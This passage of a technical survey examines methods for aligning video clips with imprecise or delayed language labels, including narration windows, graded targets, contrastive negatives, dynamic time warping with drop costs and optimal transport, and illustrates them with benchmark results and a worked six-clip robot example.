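Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours of first-person video, poses a different problem. Annotators described what the camera wearer did, and each description has a single timestamp with no start or end. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Egocentric Video-Language Pretraining*, had to choose a window around each timestamp to train their model, EgoVLP. They used the spacing of the narrations as a guide, since annotators write more often when actions are short. For a narration at time $t_i$, the window is

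$$\left[\,t_i-\frac{\beta}{2\alpha},\; t_i+\frac{\beta}{2\alpha}\,\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the average gap between narrations in that video and $\alpha$ is the average of $\beta$ over all videos, 4.9 seconds. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ serves as a length in seconds. A video with average spacing gets one-second windows, and a video of somebody harvesting crops, with a narration every 0.9 seconds, gets windows of about 0.2 seconds.

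To compare windows, Lin and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice test called EgoMCQ. The model reads a narration and picks one of five clips, so guessing scores 20%. In one version the clips come from different videos, and in the other they are consecutive clips from the same video.

| Window around the timestamp | Mean length | Accuracy, different videos | Accuracy, same video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, starting at the timestamp | 5.0 s | 87.7 | 39.7 |
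| Fixed length, centred | 5.0 s | 89.2 | 41.7 |
| From the previous narration to the next | 10.0 s | 88.1 | 40.6 |
| Centred, length $\beta$ | 4.9 s | 89.7 | 44.8 |
| Centred, length $\beta/2$ | 2.4 s | 90.2 | 49.7 |
| Centred, length $\beta/\alpha$ | 1.0 s | 89.4 | 51.5 |

Fitting the window length to each video's pace gained three points on the same-video test, though the average length barely changed. Shortening the windows gained almost seven more. Accuracy on clips from different videos hardly changed, so window length seems to affect what the model learns about timing much more than what it learns about topic. Some of the gain may be an artefact, because Lin and colleagues cut the test clips by the rule used in the last row. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a separate set of kitchen videos, changing the length from $\beta$ to $\beta/\alpha$ raised mean average precision in retrieval only from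 14.5 to 15.5.

VideoCLIP gained from wide windows and EgoVLP from narrow ones, most likely because their labels differ. Ego4D's narrations are well aligned with the video, so a narrow window around the timestamp usually contains the action. If a label came two seconds late, a one-second window could miss a short action completely. The density rule might still give a sensible window length for late labels, but the window would have to move earlier, and Lin and colleagues did not test such a shift.

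*Learning Video Representations from Large Language Models* (2022) and *EgoVLPv2* (2023) both later used this rule to extract about four million training pairs from Ego4D. *GroundNLQ @ Ego4D Natural Language Queries Challenge 2023* (2023) used the same windows as initial boundaries for training a localiser, then jittered them.

### Targets that fall off with the time offset

A wide window still makes a yes-or-no decision about each clip. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FATE*, replaced this decision with a graded one for matching sound to video. They take a two-second video clip from a ten-second recording and slide a two-second window along the soundtrack in half-second steps, which gives about 17 candidates. An audio clip at offset $\Delta$ gets the weight

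$$y(\Delta)=\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi\Delta}{2T_0}\right)\ \text{for } |\Delta|\le T_0, \qquad y(\Delta)=0\ \text{otherwise.}$$

With $T_0$ set to one second, the synchronised clip has weight 1, its neighbours on either side have ½, and all others have 0. Dividing by the total gives target shares $p_k$ of 50%, 25% and 25%. The loss is the cross-entropy

$$L=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k,\qquad q_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{s_m/\tau}},$$

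where $s_k$ is the similarity of candidate $k$ and $\tau$ is a constant. Its gradient with respect to $s_k$ is $(q_k-p_k)/\tau$, so the pull on a candidate stops when its predicted share equals its target. MIL-NCE lets the model decide how to divide the credit among candidates, which allows an early mistake to grow. Here the designer fixes the division in advance.

Guan and colleagues tested retrieval among about 850 clips, most of them from other videos. With graded targets, the model placed the right sound in the top three 34.1% of the time and the right video 30.4% of the time. With hard targets, which put all the weight on the synchronised clip, it scored 28.5% and 24.4%. The true benefit may be smaller, because a narrower kernel scored 29.8% and 28.1% even though its formula gives no weight to neighbours half a second away, which makes it equivalent to hard targets. Unless the implementation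 differs from the formula, the gap between those two runs is noise, and it reaches nearly 4 points. The test may also favour graded targets, because it grades neighbouring clips as partly relevant on the same scale used in training.

Keeping a separate vector for every moment had a larger effect. When Guan and colleagues pooled each clip into one vector but kept the same training, the score for finding the right sound fell from 34.1% to 19.3%. VideoCLIP's averaging may similarly discard timing information.

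Graded targets have not been shown to help with language, because no one has tested them there. FATE discards its text encoder, and its soundtracks are synchronised with the picture. Its targets are soft because neighbouring clips share 75% of their content, not because the labels might be wrong. A natural way to adapt them to a teacher whose labels come late would be to replace the cosine with the distribution of delays. If half the labels were on time and half were one clip late, the labelled clip and the one before it would each get half the weight. If every label were late by the same known amount, shifting them all back would be enough.

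Even poor timestamps can help a model match clips to sentences. In *Multilingual Synopses of Movie Narratives* (2024), matching by timestamp alone gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 30.1. But restricting a trained matching model to sentences within one second of the clip raised its score by 10.2 points, to 32.7.

### Correcting timestamps by agreement

The Temporal Alignment Network of Han and colleagues also starts from the time of speech, but then tries to work out where each sentence belongs. It gives a similarity $A_{k,i}$ between sentence $k$ and second $i$ of the video. The first stage of training uses

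$$L=-\sum_k \log\frac{\sum_{i\in P_k}e^{A_{k,i}/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in P_k}e^{A_{k,i}/\tau}+\sum_{j\in N_k}e^{A_{k,j}/\tau}},$$

where $P_k$ is the set of seconds during which somebody spoke the sentence and $N_k$ the set of seconds when they did not. This is the same form as MIL-NCE, with seconds of video in place of candidate sentences.

The second stage adds a simpler network, which processes video and text separately and compares them only at the end. For each sentence:

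1. Each network slides a window of the sentence's original length along the video and keeps the position with the highest average similarity.
2. If the two windows overlap, their union becomes the new timestamp. This happens for roughly 30% of sentences. The others keep their old timestamps.
3. The sentences with the highest similarity in their current windows count as alignable, meaning that they describe something visible. The rest count as unalignable and drop out of the loss above.
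4. A small output layer learns to predict which sentences are alignable.

The alignability score in the table is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen alignable sentence ranks above a randomly chosen unalignable one, so random ranking would score 50.

| Training | Sentences placed correctly | Alignability |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-NCE | 31.3 | 73.1 |
| Original timestamps | 45.8 | 73.0 |
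| Corrected, keeping 25% of sentences | 42.5 | 79.7 |
| Corrected, keeping 50% | 49.4 | 82.4 |
| Corrected, keeping 75% | 48.8 | 82.2 |

The first stage greatly improved timing but, as expected, did not help the model recognise irrelevant speech, because this stage treats every sentence as alignable. Keeping only a quarter of the sentences was worse than making no correction, even though only 30% of the narration describes anything visible. Han and colleagues suggest that such a small set lacks variety. It seems better to train on some irrelevant sentences than to discard many good ones.

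Correction also helped retrieval. On YouCook2, the simpler network ranked the right clip first for 20.1% of texts after the second stage, up from 16.8%. Some of this gain may come from longer training, because the second stage doubled the total number of training steps.

*Learning to Ground Instructional Articles in Videos through Narrations* surpassed these scores in 2023. *Learning to Localize Actions in Instructional Videos with LLM-Based Multi-Pathway Text-Video Alignment* (2024) still used the same 80 videos as a test.

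Agreement between two networks catches random errors well but is much weaker against a delay that affects every label, because both networks learn from the same late timestamps in the first stage and can agree on the same wrong window. Correction is still possible if the late window contains part of the behaviour. In the six-clip example, the window for "open the drawer" covers the second half of the opening and the idle clip after it. If other recordings have something different after the opening, clip 2 is the only part that keeps recurring with the sentence. Clip 1 looks like clip 2, so the model may well move the window back by one clip. If the delay is longer than the behaviour, the window contains none of it, so the correction has no correct clip to start from. The correction also never changes a window's length before taking the union, so it can't narrow a window that is too wide.

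### Non-matches from the same video

Non-matching clips from other videos mostly train the model to recognize topics. If the sentence mentions a drawer and the alternatives show gardens and car engines, the model can pick the right clip without distinguishing opening from closing. Clips from the same video share the room, the person and often the objects, so telling them apart requires attention to actions and timing. But when labels are mistimed, some of the clips treated as non-matching show what the sentence describes.

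Here is what Han and colleagues' first-stage loss does with the six clips, where each label comes one clip late:

| Sentence | Matches in the loss | Non-matches in the loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open the drawer" | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | clip 3 does not match, clip 1 does |
| "pick up the red block" | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | clip 6 does not match, clip 4 does |

Two of the eight non-matches are false. The third sentence has no clip, so it contributes nothing.

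A false non-match does more damage than its share suggests. The loss pushes each non-match $j$ down in proportion to $e^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is its score. Suppose the model already scores clips 1 and 2 at 2 for "open the drawer", which is correct, and the other four at 0. With $\tau=1$, the push on clip 1 is

$$\frac{e^2}{2e^2+4}\approx 0.39,$$

while clips 4, 5 and 6 each get about 0.05. The strongest push falls on the one clip that should not get any. Meanwhile the loss pulls clip 2 up, so the network has to separate the first half of the opening from the second. The better the model already understands the sentence, the worse this becomes.

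Clips from other recordings largely avoid this error. If there were 34 equally common tasks, the number CALVIN tests, a random clip from another recording would match the sentence about 3% of the time. If the robot always works at the same desk, the model may even learn more than topic from such clips, because every recording has the same background. Xu and colleagues aimed for something similar with web video. Before each pass through the data, VideoCLIP groups videos with similar vectors into the same batch, so a fried-rice video is likely to be compared with other cooking videos. They found these harder to tell apart than clips from the same video. However, two videos of the same recipe may contain the same step, which would cause the same error.

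With accurate labels, both kinds of non-match are useful. Training FATE only across videos gave 19.8% for finding the right sound, training only within videos gave 15.6%, and combining them gave 34.1%. Lin and colleagues added one extra non-match per clip and measured accuracy on the same-video questions:

| Extra non-match | Accuracy, same video |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| Random clip from the dataset | 49.9 |
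| Clip from the same video | 53.0 |
| Clip from the same video, within one minute | 54.5 |

The random clip made results slightly worse, so the gain came from where the clips were taken, not their number. But Ego4D's labels are well timed, so this experiment shows the benefit of same-video clips without the drawback they would have with mistimed labels.

Miech and colleagues had also found a net benefit on the mistimed narration of HowTo100M, with a gain of almost eight points on CrossTask. The damage was probably limited because a moment drawn at random from a 6.5-minute video lies within ten seconds of a given label only about 5% of the time.

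A possible compromise is to take non-matching clips from the same video but leave a gap around each label. In the six-clip example, leaving out one clip on either side of each label removes both false non-matches. The two false matches remain, and the model loses the comparisons that would teach it exactly where an action starts. *Zero-shot Video Moment Retrieval With Off-the-Shelf Models* (2022) filtered by content instead, taking non-matching frames from the same video only if CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, gave them a low similarity to the query. Fine-tuning CLIP this way improved first-choice accuracy by about two points, a gain the paper describes as preliminary and not significant.

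### Contrastive losses at the boundary

In video grounding, *CVA* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains on the first and last clips of hand-marked moments instead of leaving a gap. It makes two versions of a video by replacing some of the background with clips from another video. The loss pulls a boundary clip's features towards those of the same clip in the other version, and pushes them away from those of the two nearest background clips and the five other background clips that resemble it most.

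Moon and colleagues tested on QVHighlights, a set of YouTube videos with marked moments for each query. The score is the share of queries for which the top prediction overlaps the true moment by at least 0.7. Adding the boundary loss raised it from 52.0% to 53.0%, and from 52.6% to 54.8% in a model with a stronger encoder. Avoiding false non-matches helped more. The score was 48.4% when replacement clips were chosen at random from the other video, and 52.0% when they excluded clips that resembled the query too closely or were too dissimilar to be useful.

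CVA claims the best results on several benchmarks, but its comparison leaves out *Sparse-Dense Side-Tuner for efficient Video Temporal Grounding* (Pujol-Perich, Escalera and Clapés, 2025), which makes a similar claim using a different video network. The boundary loss depends on accurate boundaries. With the late label "open the drawer", the marked moment would start at clip 2, and the loss would push it away from clip 1, which shows the same action. Such a loss makes more sense after another method has corrected the labels.

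### Verbs, relations and order

EgoVLP's final loss, EgoNCE, combines nearby non-matches with extra matches. The model trained with it scored 90.6% on questions whose clips come from different videos, but 57.2% when the clips come from the same video. In one of these harder questions, most of the clips show the same paintbrush, which the person holds, turns, shifts or puts down. Recognising the brush helps little, and the model often fails to recognise the action.

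Lin and colleagues also counted two pairs in a batch as matching if their narrations shared certain words. Requiring both a shared noun and a shared verb raised same-video accuracy by 2.1 points. Requiring only a shared verb lowered it by 1.0 points, and requiring only a shared noun lowered it by 9.2. The drop with nouns alone makes sense because neighbouring clips tend to involve the same objects, and counting every pair with the same object as a match trains the model to ignore what the person is doing with it.

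The rule that worked best would still be a poor choice for instructions. "Pick up the red block" and "pick up the blue block" share a noun and a verb, so the loss would treat each sentence as correct for both clips. Mees and colleagues added a contrastive loss to their policy to prevent this confusion. The rule also ignores relations, since "put the red ball next to the green box" has the same nouns and verb as the sentence with the colours swapped.

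The text encoder also limits what these models can learn. Han and colleagues' encoder ignores word order, as MIL-NCE's does. VideoCLIP and EgoVLP use Transformers, which can represent word order, but the loss rewards using it only when a batch contains two sentences that differ in who does what to which object. Such pairs are rare in ordinary narration, so some later work adds deliberately altered captions. EgoMCQ does not test whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar verbs and nouns, because it splits training and test data by video and does not hold any verb-noun combinations out of training.

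The order of events gets even less attention. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that EgoVLP does not model long-term dependencies within a video. Han and colleagues give their network the time of each second of video but no position for the sentences. They did this because narrators often describe steps out of order, which in their view rules out methods that assume a fixed order. But when the network processes "put it in the drawer", it can use "pick up the red block" but has no information about which sentence was said first.

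## Dynamic time warping and losses that may drop unmatched parts

A teacher who describes a robot's behaviour a few seconds late usually still describes it in the right order. Dynamic time warping (DTW), which Sakoe and Chiba developed for speech recognition in the 1970s, relies on this order, while bags of candidate sentences and contrastive losses ignore it. Given two sequences, such as the sentences and clips of one recording, DTW finds the monotonic alignment, a matching that keeps both sequences in their original order, with the smallest total distance between matched items.

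The only text it needs is a task sketch, which lists the subtasks in the order they happened, without times. Because DTW ignores timestamps, a delay of any length is harmless as long as the order stays the same. It can even use the third sentence of the six-clip example, which arrived after the recording had ended.

### How the alignment works

Write $C_{i,j}$ for the cost of matching sentence $i$ to clip $j$, which is low when the two fit. With $K$ sentences and $N$ clips, these costs form a grid, and an alignment is a path through it. The path must obey three constraints:

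- Order: it never returns to an earlier sentence or clip.
- Continuity: it never skips a sentence or a clip.
- Matched endpoints: the first sentence goes with the first clip, and the last sentence with the last clip.

Three sentences and six clips already allow 61 such paths, and the number grows exponentially with length. DTW avoids listing them by working through the grid cell by cell. If $D_{i,j}$ is the cost of the cheapest alignment of the first $i$ sentences with the first $j$ clips, then

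$$D_{i,j} = \min\{D_{i,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j}\} + C_{i,j},$$

with $D_{0,0}=0$ and infinite values elsewhere along the outer edge. The three options are to keep the same sentence for another clip, to move to the next sentence and the next clip together, or to match the same clip to another sentence. The last cell, $D_{K,N}$, holds the total cost, and tracing back the cheapest choices recovers the path.

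Suppose a model produces the following match costs for the six clips. The running totals $D_{i,j}$ are in brackets.

| Sentence | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Clip 5 | Clip 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open the drawer" | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.3) | 0.9 (1.2) | 0.8 (2.0) | 0.9 (2.9) | 0.7 (3.6) |
| "pick up the red block" | 0.8 (0.9) | 0.9 (1.0) | 0.9 (1.2) | 0.2 (1.4) | 0.1 (1.5) | 0.6 (2.1) |
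| "put it in the drawer" | 0.7 (1.6) | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.9 (1.9) | 0.7 (1.9) | 0.6 (2.0) | 0.1 (1.6) |

The lowest-cost alignment has a total cost of 1.6 and gives the right sentence to all five clips that show a described behaviour. The robot idles in clip 3, but continuity forces a match there too, which adds 0.9, more than half the total. The first two sentences have the same cost at that clip, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

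This example starts with good match costs. The model doesn't have them when training begins, so the alignment also has to work as a loss that the model can learn them from.

### A soft minimum makes it trainable

With an ordinary minimum, the gradient of the total cost is 1 for each match on the best path and 0 for every other match. A tiny change in the costs can switch the best path and make the gradient jump. In the example, a slightly lower cost for either of the first two sentences at clip 3 would give that sentence the whole clip.

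Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, removed these jumps by replacing the minimum in the recursion with

$$\min{}^{\gamma}\{a_1,\dots,a_n\} = -\gamma\log\sum_{k} e^{-a_k/\gamma}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls the smoothing, and the result approaches the ordinary minimum as $\gamma$ approaches zero. The recursion now includes every alignment, giving one with total cost $c$ a weight of $e^{-c/\gamma}$. The gradient with respect to $C_{i,j}$ is the share of the total weight held by alignments that match sentence $i$ to clip $j$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the two tied alignments in the example have equal weight, and one whose total cost is 0.1 higher has 37% of the weight of either. Cuturi and Blondel compute all the shares in one backward pass over the grid, so the amount of computation stays proportional to $K\times N$.

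MIL-NCE similarly divides credit among candidate sentences in proportion to their exponentiated scores. Soft-DTW assigns credit to whole alignments, so a clip's share for one sentence also depends on how well the other clips fit the other sentences. Clips 5 and 6 had identical bags of candidates in the multiple-instance version of the example, but in soft-DTW their order helps distinguish them.

Soft-DTW has some flaws as a measure of distance. As *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) points out, its value can be negative, and with squared Euclidean costs a series is never its own closest match. The proposed correction subtracts each series' cost against itself:

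$$D_\gamma(x,y) = \mathrm{sDTW}(x,y) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sDTW}(x,x) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sDTW}(y,y).$$

*Soft-MSM* (2026) restates that this version is never negative and equals zero for identical series. The correction probably matters more for averaging time series, one of the original uses of soft-DTW, than for matching sentences to clips, which don't need to be identical.

### Why lowering the alignment cost is not enough

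A network can minimize a loss that only rewards low alignment cost without learning anything. If the cost is the distance between clip and sentence vectors, the network can reduce it to zero by producing the same vector for every clip and every sentence. In a less extreme failure, the alignment keeps the subtasks in order but gives some of them only a single frame each. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2019) describe this in *D3TW* as a common problem for earlier methods that trained on task sketches.

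Their remedy is to compare the correct sketch $\ell^+$ with randomly sampled wrong ones, $\ell^-$. With $\psi(\ell,X)$ for the soft alignment cost of a sketch and a video, the loss in its usual form is

$$L = \sum_{\ell^-}\max\big(0,\; \psi(\ell^+,X)-\psi(\ell^-,X)+\beta\big).$$

The correct sketch must have an alignment cost at least $\beta$ lower than that of each wrong sketch. (*D3TW* prints the formula with $\beta$ in a different place, presumably by mistake. That version would let training stop while a wrong sketch still had a lower cost than the correct one.) Identical vectors no longer minimise the loss, because they give all sketches of the same length the same cost, which leaves a loss of $\beta$ for each wrong one.

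The wrong sketches affect what the model learns from this comparison. If a wrong sketch is about watering plants, detecting a drawer is enough to reject it. A sketch with the same three sentences in a different order would be much more informative, because the model can reject it only by learning when each event happens.

Chang and colleagues also drop the third option in the recursion, so each frame gets exactly one action. The cost of assigning an action to a frame is computed from the network's probability for that action divided by the action's frequency, so that common actions are not favoured just for being common. The paper reports the best results at the time on two video datasets, both for aligning a given sketch and for labelling frames without one. Both tasks are localisation, and in both the method must still give every frame an action from the sketch.

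### Letting clips go unmatched

Dvornik, Hadji and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-DTW*, allow the alignment to leave clip $j$ unmatched for a price $d_j$, its drop cost. The algorithm keeps two tables. $M_{i,j}$ is the cheapest cost if clip $j$ matches sentence $i$, and $U_{i,j}$ is the cheapest cost if the alignment leaves clip $j$ unmatched:

$$M_{i,j} = \min\{D_{i,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j-1},\; M_{i-1,j}\} + C_{i,j},$$
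$$U_{i,j} = D_{i,j-1} + d_j,$$
$$D_{i,j} = \min\{M_{i,j},\; U_{i,j}\}.$$

The last option in the first line uses the match table $M$ rather than $D$, so a clip can match a second sentence only if it has already matched the one before. This prevents a clip from being both dropped and matched. At the edges, $D_{0,j}$ is the sum of the first $j$ drop costs, which allows the recording to begin with irrelevant clips. $D_{i,0}$ is infinite for every sentence, so each sentence must match at least one clip. The recurrence keeps only the order constraint from the three constraints on ordinary DTW.

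In the example, take a drop cost of 0.3 and consider clip 3 after the drawer has opened. Matching it to "open the drawer" brings the running total from 0.3 to 1.2, while dropping it brings the total to 0.6. The full results are:

| Method | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Clip 5 | Clip 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DTW | open | open | open or pick up | pick up | pick up | put in | 1.6 |
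| Drop cost 0.3 | open | open | dropped | pick up | pick up | put in | 1.0 |
| Drop cost 0.15 | open | dropped | dropped | dropped | pick up | put in | 0.75 |

Any drop cost between 0.2 and 0.9 gives the correct alignment here. At 0.15, the alignment also drops clips 2 and 4, which had correct matches with a cost of 0.2. This lowers the total cost but makes the alignment worse, so minimising the total cost is a bad way to choose the drop cost.

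Plain DTW's error is usually worse for behavioural cloning, because labelling the idle clip would teach the policy to stand still some of the time. But a drop cost that is too low is also harmful, because the clips it removes tend to be ambiguous ones near transitions. Clip 4, for example, shows how to start picking up the block after opening the drawer.

### Fixed, percentile and learned drop costs

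The simplest choice is one constant for every clip. It has to suit the scale of the match costs, and that scale changes while the model trains.

Dvornik and colleagues therefore also set the drop cost to a percentile of all the match costs in the recording. The example has 18 match costs. Setting the drop cost to their 10th percentile, 0.1, would drop clips 2, 3 and 4. The 30th percentile, 0.6, gives the correct alignment. At the 90th percentile, 0.9, dropping the idle clip no longer lowers the total cost.

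The right percentile depends on the length of the sketch. If each clip has at most one correct sentence, correct matches fill at most a third of the grid with three sentences and a tenth with ten. With ten sentences, the 30th percentile would fall among the wrong matches, so more idle clips could be matched instead of dropped. The choice had only a moderate effect on CrossTask, where step recall was 47.5% at the 10th percentile, 48.9% at the 30th and 44.6% at the 90th.

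The third option is to learn the drop costs. A small network $f$ turns the average sentence vector $\bar z$ into another vector, and the drop cost of a clip with vector $x_j$ is the dot product

$$d_j = x_j\cdot f(\bar z).$$

This lets the drop cost depend on what the clip shows and on the task. But the alignment loss falls whenever the drop cost of a dropped clip falls, so minimizing that loss alone would push drop costs down until each sentence kept a single clip. That doesn't seem to have happened in the experiments, where learned drop costs gave the best CrossTask recall, 49.7%.

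A longer version of the algorithm can also drop sentences, such as greetings. It uses four tables, one for each combination of matching or dropping the current clip and the current sentence. Suppose the penalty is $d^z$ for dropping a sentence and $d^x$ for dropping a clip. A sentence's first match lowers the total penalty if the match adds less than $d^x+d^z$, because it avoids both drop penalties. Each further clip matched to that sentence must add less than $d^x$, because it avoids only the penalty for dropping that clip.

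### The synthetic noise test

Dvornik and colleagues first tested the algorithm without training it. They made short videos of a handwritten digit moving along one of eight paths, such as a circle or a figure of eight. Ten digits and eight paths gave 80 combinations. For each combination, one video showed the whole path and another showed part of it. The partial video was the query, and the algorithm had to find the full video with the same digit and path. To add noise, they blurred a random share of the query's frames.

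At the highest noise level, Drop-DTW ranked the correct video first eight times as often as plain DTW. The frame features came from a network that recognises digits with 99.5% accuracy, and cross-validation had set the drop cost to 0.3. Blurred digits are also easy to spot, so the test shows that the algorithm works in the favourable case where outliers are distinctive. Idle periods in robot video are less distinctive, because an idle arm looks much like one that is about to move.

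In a second test, each sequence joined five to seven partial videos, two of which showed the target digit and path. Drop-DTW had to find both. The query contained two copies of the target, so the number of matches was given in advance. Over 1,000 sequences, Drop-DTW labelled 97.1% of frames correctly, and its intervals overlapped the true ones by 91.2%.

### Localising steps in how-to videos

The more realistic tests use CrossTask, COIN (how-to videos covering ten times as many tasks as CrossTask) and YouCook2. The model receives a video and an ordered list of its steps, and must find when each step happens. It is trained with the same kind of list, without the times of the steps.

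Dvornik and colleagues started from the features of a pretrained MIL-NCE model and trained two extra layers on the video side only. For each clip, the match cost compares the sentences within the recording:

$$C_{i,j} = -\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k\cdot x_j}}.$$

This cost is itself discriminative, so if all the vectors are identical, each match has a cost of $\log K$ instead of zero. But it doesn't remove every trivial solution, because most clips can still drift towards the most frequent step in the dataset.

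The team therefore added a clustering loss that ignores order. For each sentence, it averages the clips, weighting those that resemble the sentence more heavily, and trains this average to match that sentence and no other. This is similar to multiple-instance learning with a bag of clips. The table gives step recall followed by overlap, both in per cent.

| Training on top of the MIL-NCE features | CrossTask | COIN | YouCook2 |
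|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 / 20.9 | 33.0 / 23.3 | 70.7 / 43.7 |
| DTW without dropping | 29.6 / 9.0 | 29.1 / 17.8 | 70.2 / 39.7 |
| Drop-DTW | 33.8 / 14.2 | 30.6 / 20.1 | 71.5 / 41.6 |
| Clustering loss | 43.4 / 29.8 | 37.7 / 27.6 | 75.8 / 47.3 |
| DTW without dropping, and clustering | 43.1 / 30.5 | 37.7 / 27.7 | 75.3 / 47.5 |
| Drop-DTW (30th percentile) and clustering | 48.9 / 34.2 | 40.8 / 29.5 | 77.4 / 49.4 |
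| Drop-DTW (learned cost) and clustering | 49.7 / 36.9 | 42.8 / 29.5 | 76.8 / 48.4 |

The Drop-DTW loss alone made the pretrained features worse on CrossTask and COIN. The clustering loss, which uses no information about order, improved them on all three datasets. Adding order information to the clustering loss through ordinary DTW barely helped, while adding it through Drop-DTW raised recall by 5.5 points on CrossTask, 3.1 on COIN and 1.6 on YouCook2. So order contains useful information about timing, but the model can use it only if the loss can leave irrelevant clips unmatched and is combined with another loss that keeps the sentences distinct.

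The soft minimum mattered less. Dvornik and colleagues used a different smooth minimum, a weighted average of the options, which gave 48.9% recall on CrossTask, compared with 48.3% for an ordinary minimum and 46.1% for Cuturi and Blondel's soft minimum.

Dropping also helps when aligning with a model that is already trained. On CrossTask with the untrained MIL-NCE features, plain DTW labelled 11.2% of frames correctly, because it had to assign a step to every frame and most frames show none. Removing poorly matching clips before running DTW raised accuracy to 60.1% and overlap from 10.1% to 13.8%. Drop-DTW, which drops and aligns together, reached 66.9% accuracy and 20.9% overlap. The paper's own comparison lists 70.2% and 30.5% for Drop-DTW, but it reports the same figures for features trained with DTW and clustering, so the lower pair seems the fairer comparison.

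Even the best result is too imprecise for cloning a policy directly. If the predicted and true intervals have the same total length, an overlap of 36.9% means about 46% of the predicted time falls outside the correct step. The same calculation for YouCook2 gives about 34%. Robot recordings on a familiar desk may well be easier than web videos, but these experiments don't show that.

They also don't test noisy text, since every listed step occurs in the video. The closest evidence comes from a task without language, matching sound to video, where Dvornik and colleagues trained a model with a loss that can drop unmatched parts of either. Compared with training on DTW without dropping, accuracy rose modestly, from 39.8% to 41.1% for finding the picture from the sound and from 33.9% to 35.8% for finding the sound from the picture.

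### When the teacher describes things out of order

A monotonic alignment depends on its labels being in the right order, but a teacher may forget to mention a drawer until halfway through a description. Han and colleagues left sentence order out of their Temporal Alignment Network for this reason, and Dvornik and colleagues name strict order as a limitation of Drop-DTW.

Suppose the teacher in the six-clip example mentions the last two actions in reverse, so the list reads "open the drawer", "put it in the drawer", "pick up the red block". With a drop cost of 0.3 for clips and no option to drop sentences, the lowest-cost alignment now has a total cost of 1.7. It labels clip 4, where the robot starts to pick up the block, as "put it in the drawer", and it drops clip 6, which shows that action.

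If the alignment can also drop sentences at a penalty of 0.3 each, the lowest total penalty is 1.5. That alignment drops "put it in the drawer" and clip 6, and labels everything else correctly. This turns the order error into a missing label, which does far less damage to a cloned policy. That is a good reason to allow both sentences and clips to be dropped, even when every sentence is true.

Another option is to try several orders. When Chang and colleagues label a video without a given sketch, they align it to a set of candidate sketches and keep the best. This could also work when the spoken order is doubtful, since the true order in the example has a DTW loss of 1.0 and the spoken one 1.7. Ten sentences have 3.6 million possible orders but only nine swaps of neighbouring sentences, and an accidental misordering will often be one of those swaps. However, with a half-trained model the order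 with the lowest loss may be wrong, and the search would then discard the information that made DTW useful.

### Optimal transport with a reject option

Optimal transport drops the order constraint altogether. It treats each clip as a quantity of material to distribute among the sentences. If $T_{i,j}$ is the amount that goes from clip $j$ to sentence $i$, the aim is to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{i,j}\,T_{i,j}$$

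while using up all the material and giving each sentence its fixed share. In the six-clip example with equal shares, each sentence receives two clips. Clips 1 and 2 go to "open the drawer", clips 4 and 5 to "pick up the red block", and clips 3 and 6 to "put it in the drawer", for a total of 1.6. The idle clip ends up with the only sentence that has room for it. The order in which the teacher spoke makes no difference.

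Two changes fix the problem with the idle clip. The first relaxes the shares, since subtasks don't all take the same time. The second adds a reject option, an extra destination that accepts any clip for a fixed penalty. If that penalty is 0.3 and each sentence can match any number of clips, the total falls to 1.0 and the alignment is correct, again regardless of the order of the sentences.

Chandra and Roy (2025), in *REMAP*, use both changes to align videos of the same task with each other. There is no text, and the aim is to discover the steps of a task from the videos alone. The core of their objective is

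$$(1-\rho)\sum_{i,j} C_{i,j}T_{i,j} \;-\; \rho\sum_{i,k,j,l} A_{i,k}\,B_{j,l}\,T_{i,j}\,T_{k,l},$$

where $i$ and $k$ are frames of one video, $j$ and $l$ are frames of the other, and $A$ and $B$ are large for frames that are close in time. The second sum rewards sending neighbouring frames to neighbouring frames. It preserves closeness but not direction, because a video played backwards has the same neighbours. A further term favours matches at similar relative positions in the two videos, and this preference weakens as training proceeds. Order thus becomes something that strong visual evidence can override.

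REMAP's results are strong, but partial matching explains little of the improvement. On CrossTask, its F1 score was 61.4, compared with 40.4 for the best earlier transport method. A version of REMAP without partial transport already reached 60.6. Across the eight datasets in the two main comparisons, the partial version added between 0.5 and 1.8 points. Chandra and Roy call partial alignment a necessary principle, which seems too strong for gains of this size. (These scores are not comparable with Drop-DTW's, because REMAP has no list of steps.)

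The reject option absorbs more when more of the material is irrelevant. It absorbed 21% of the material on a dataset where 79% of frames belong to a step, and 50% on one where only 23% do. Since 77% of frames in the second dataset are background, at least a third of that background must still have been matched.

The main ablations don't separate videos with reordered steps from videos in the usual order, so it's unclear how much the relaxed order contributes. For language labels, relaxing the order can also discard useful evidence. Putting a block into a drawer and taking it out involve many of the same frames, and when a model can't yet tell the two apart, their order may be the best evidence of which is which. A teacher who speaks while watching rarely reverses events, so strict order with dropping unmatched parts of both sequences looks like the better default for live narration. Descriptions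 written from memory may need the relaxed order.

### Aligning demonstrations for robots

In robotics, DTW has helped train a policy, although it aligned two recordings of the same task rather than a recording and its language labels. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a two-armed robot to carry out a task after seeing one video of a person doing it. People and robots work at different speeds, so the frame halfway through the video often shows a different stage of the task from the frame halfway through the robot's trajectory.

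Before training the policy, Chen and colleagues align each video with a robot trajectory of the same task. The loss combines a smooth form of DTW with cycle consistency. The cycle-consistency term matches each frame to a moment in the other recording, matches that moment back to the first recording, and penalises the distance between the result and the starting frame. D3TW and Drop-DTW also combine an alignment cost with a second objective.

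The alignment then determines what the policy must predict:

1. For the robot's current step, find the matching frame of the video.
2. Take the next frames of the video from that point.
3. Find the robot steps that match those frames.
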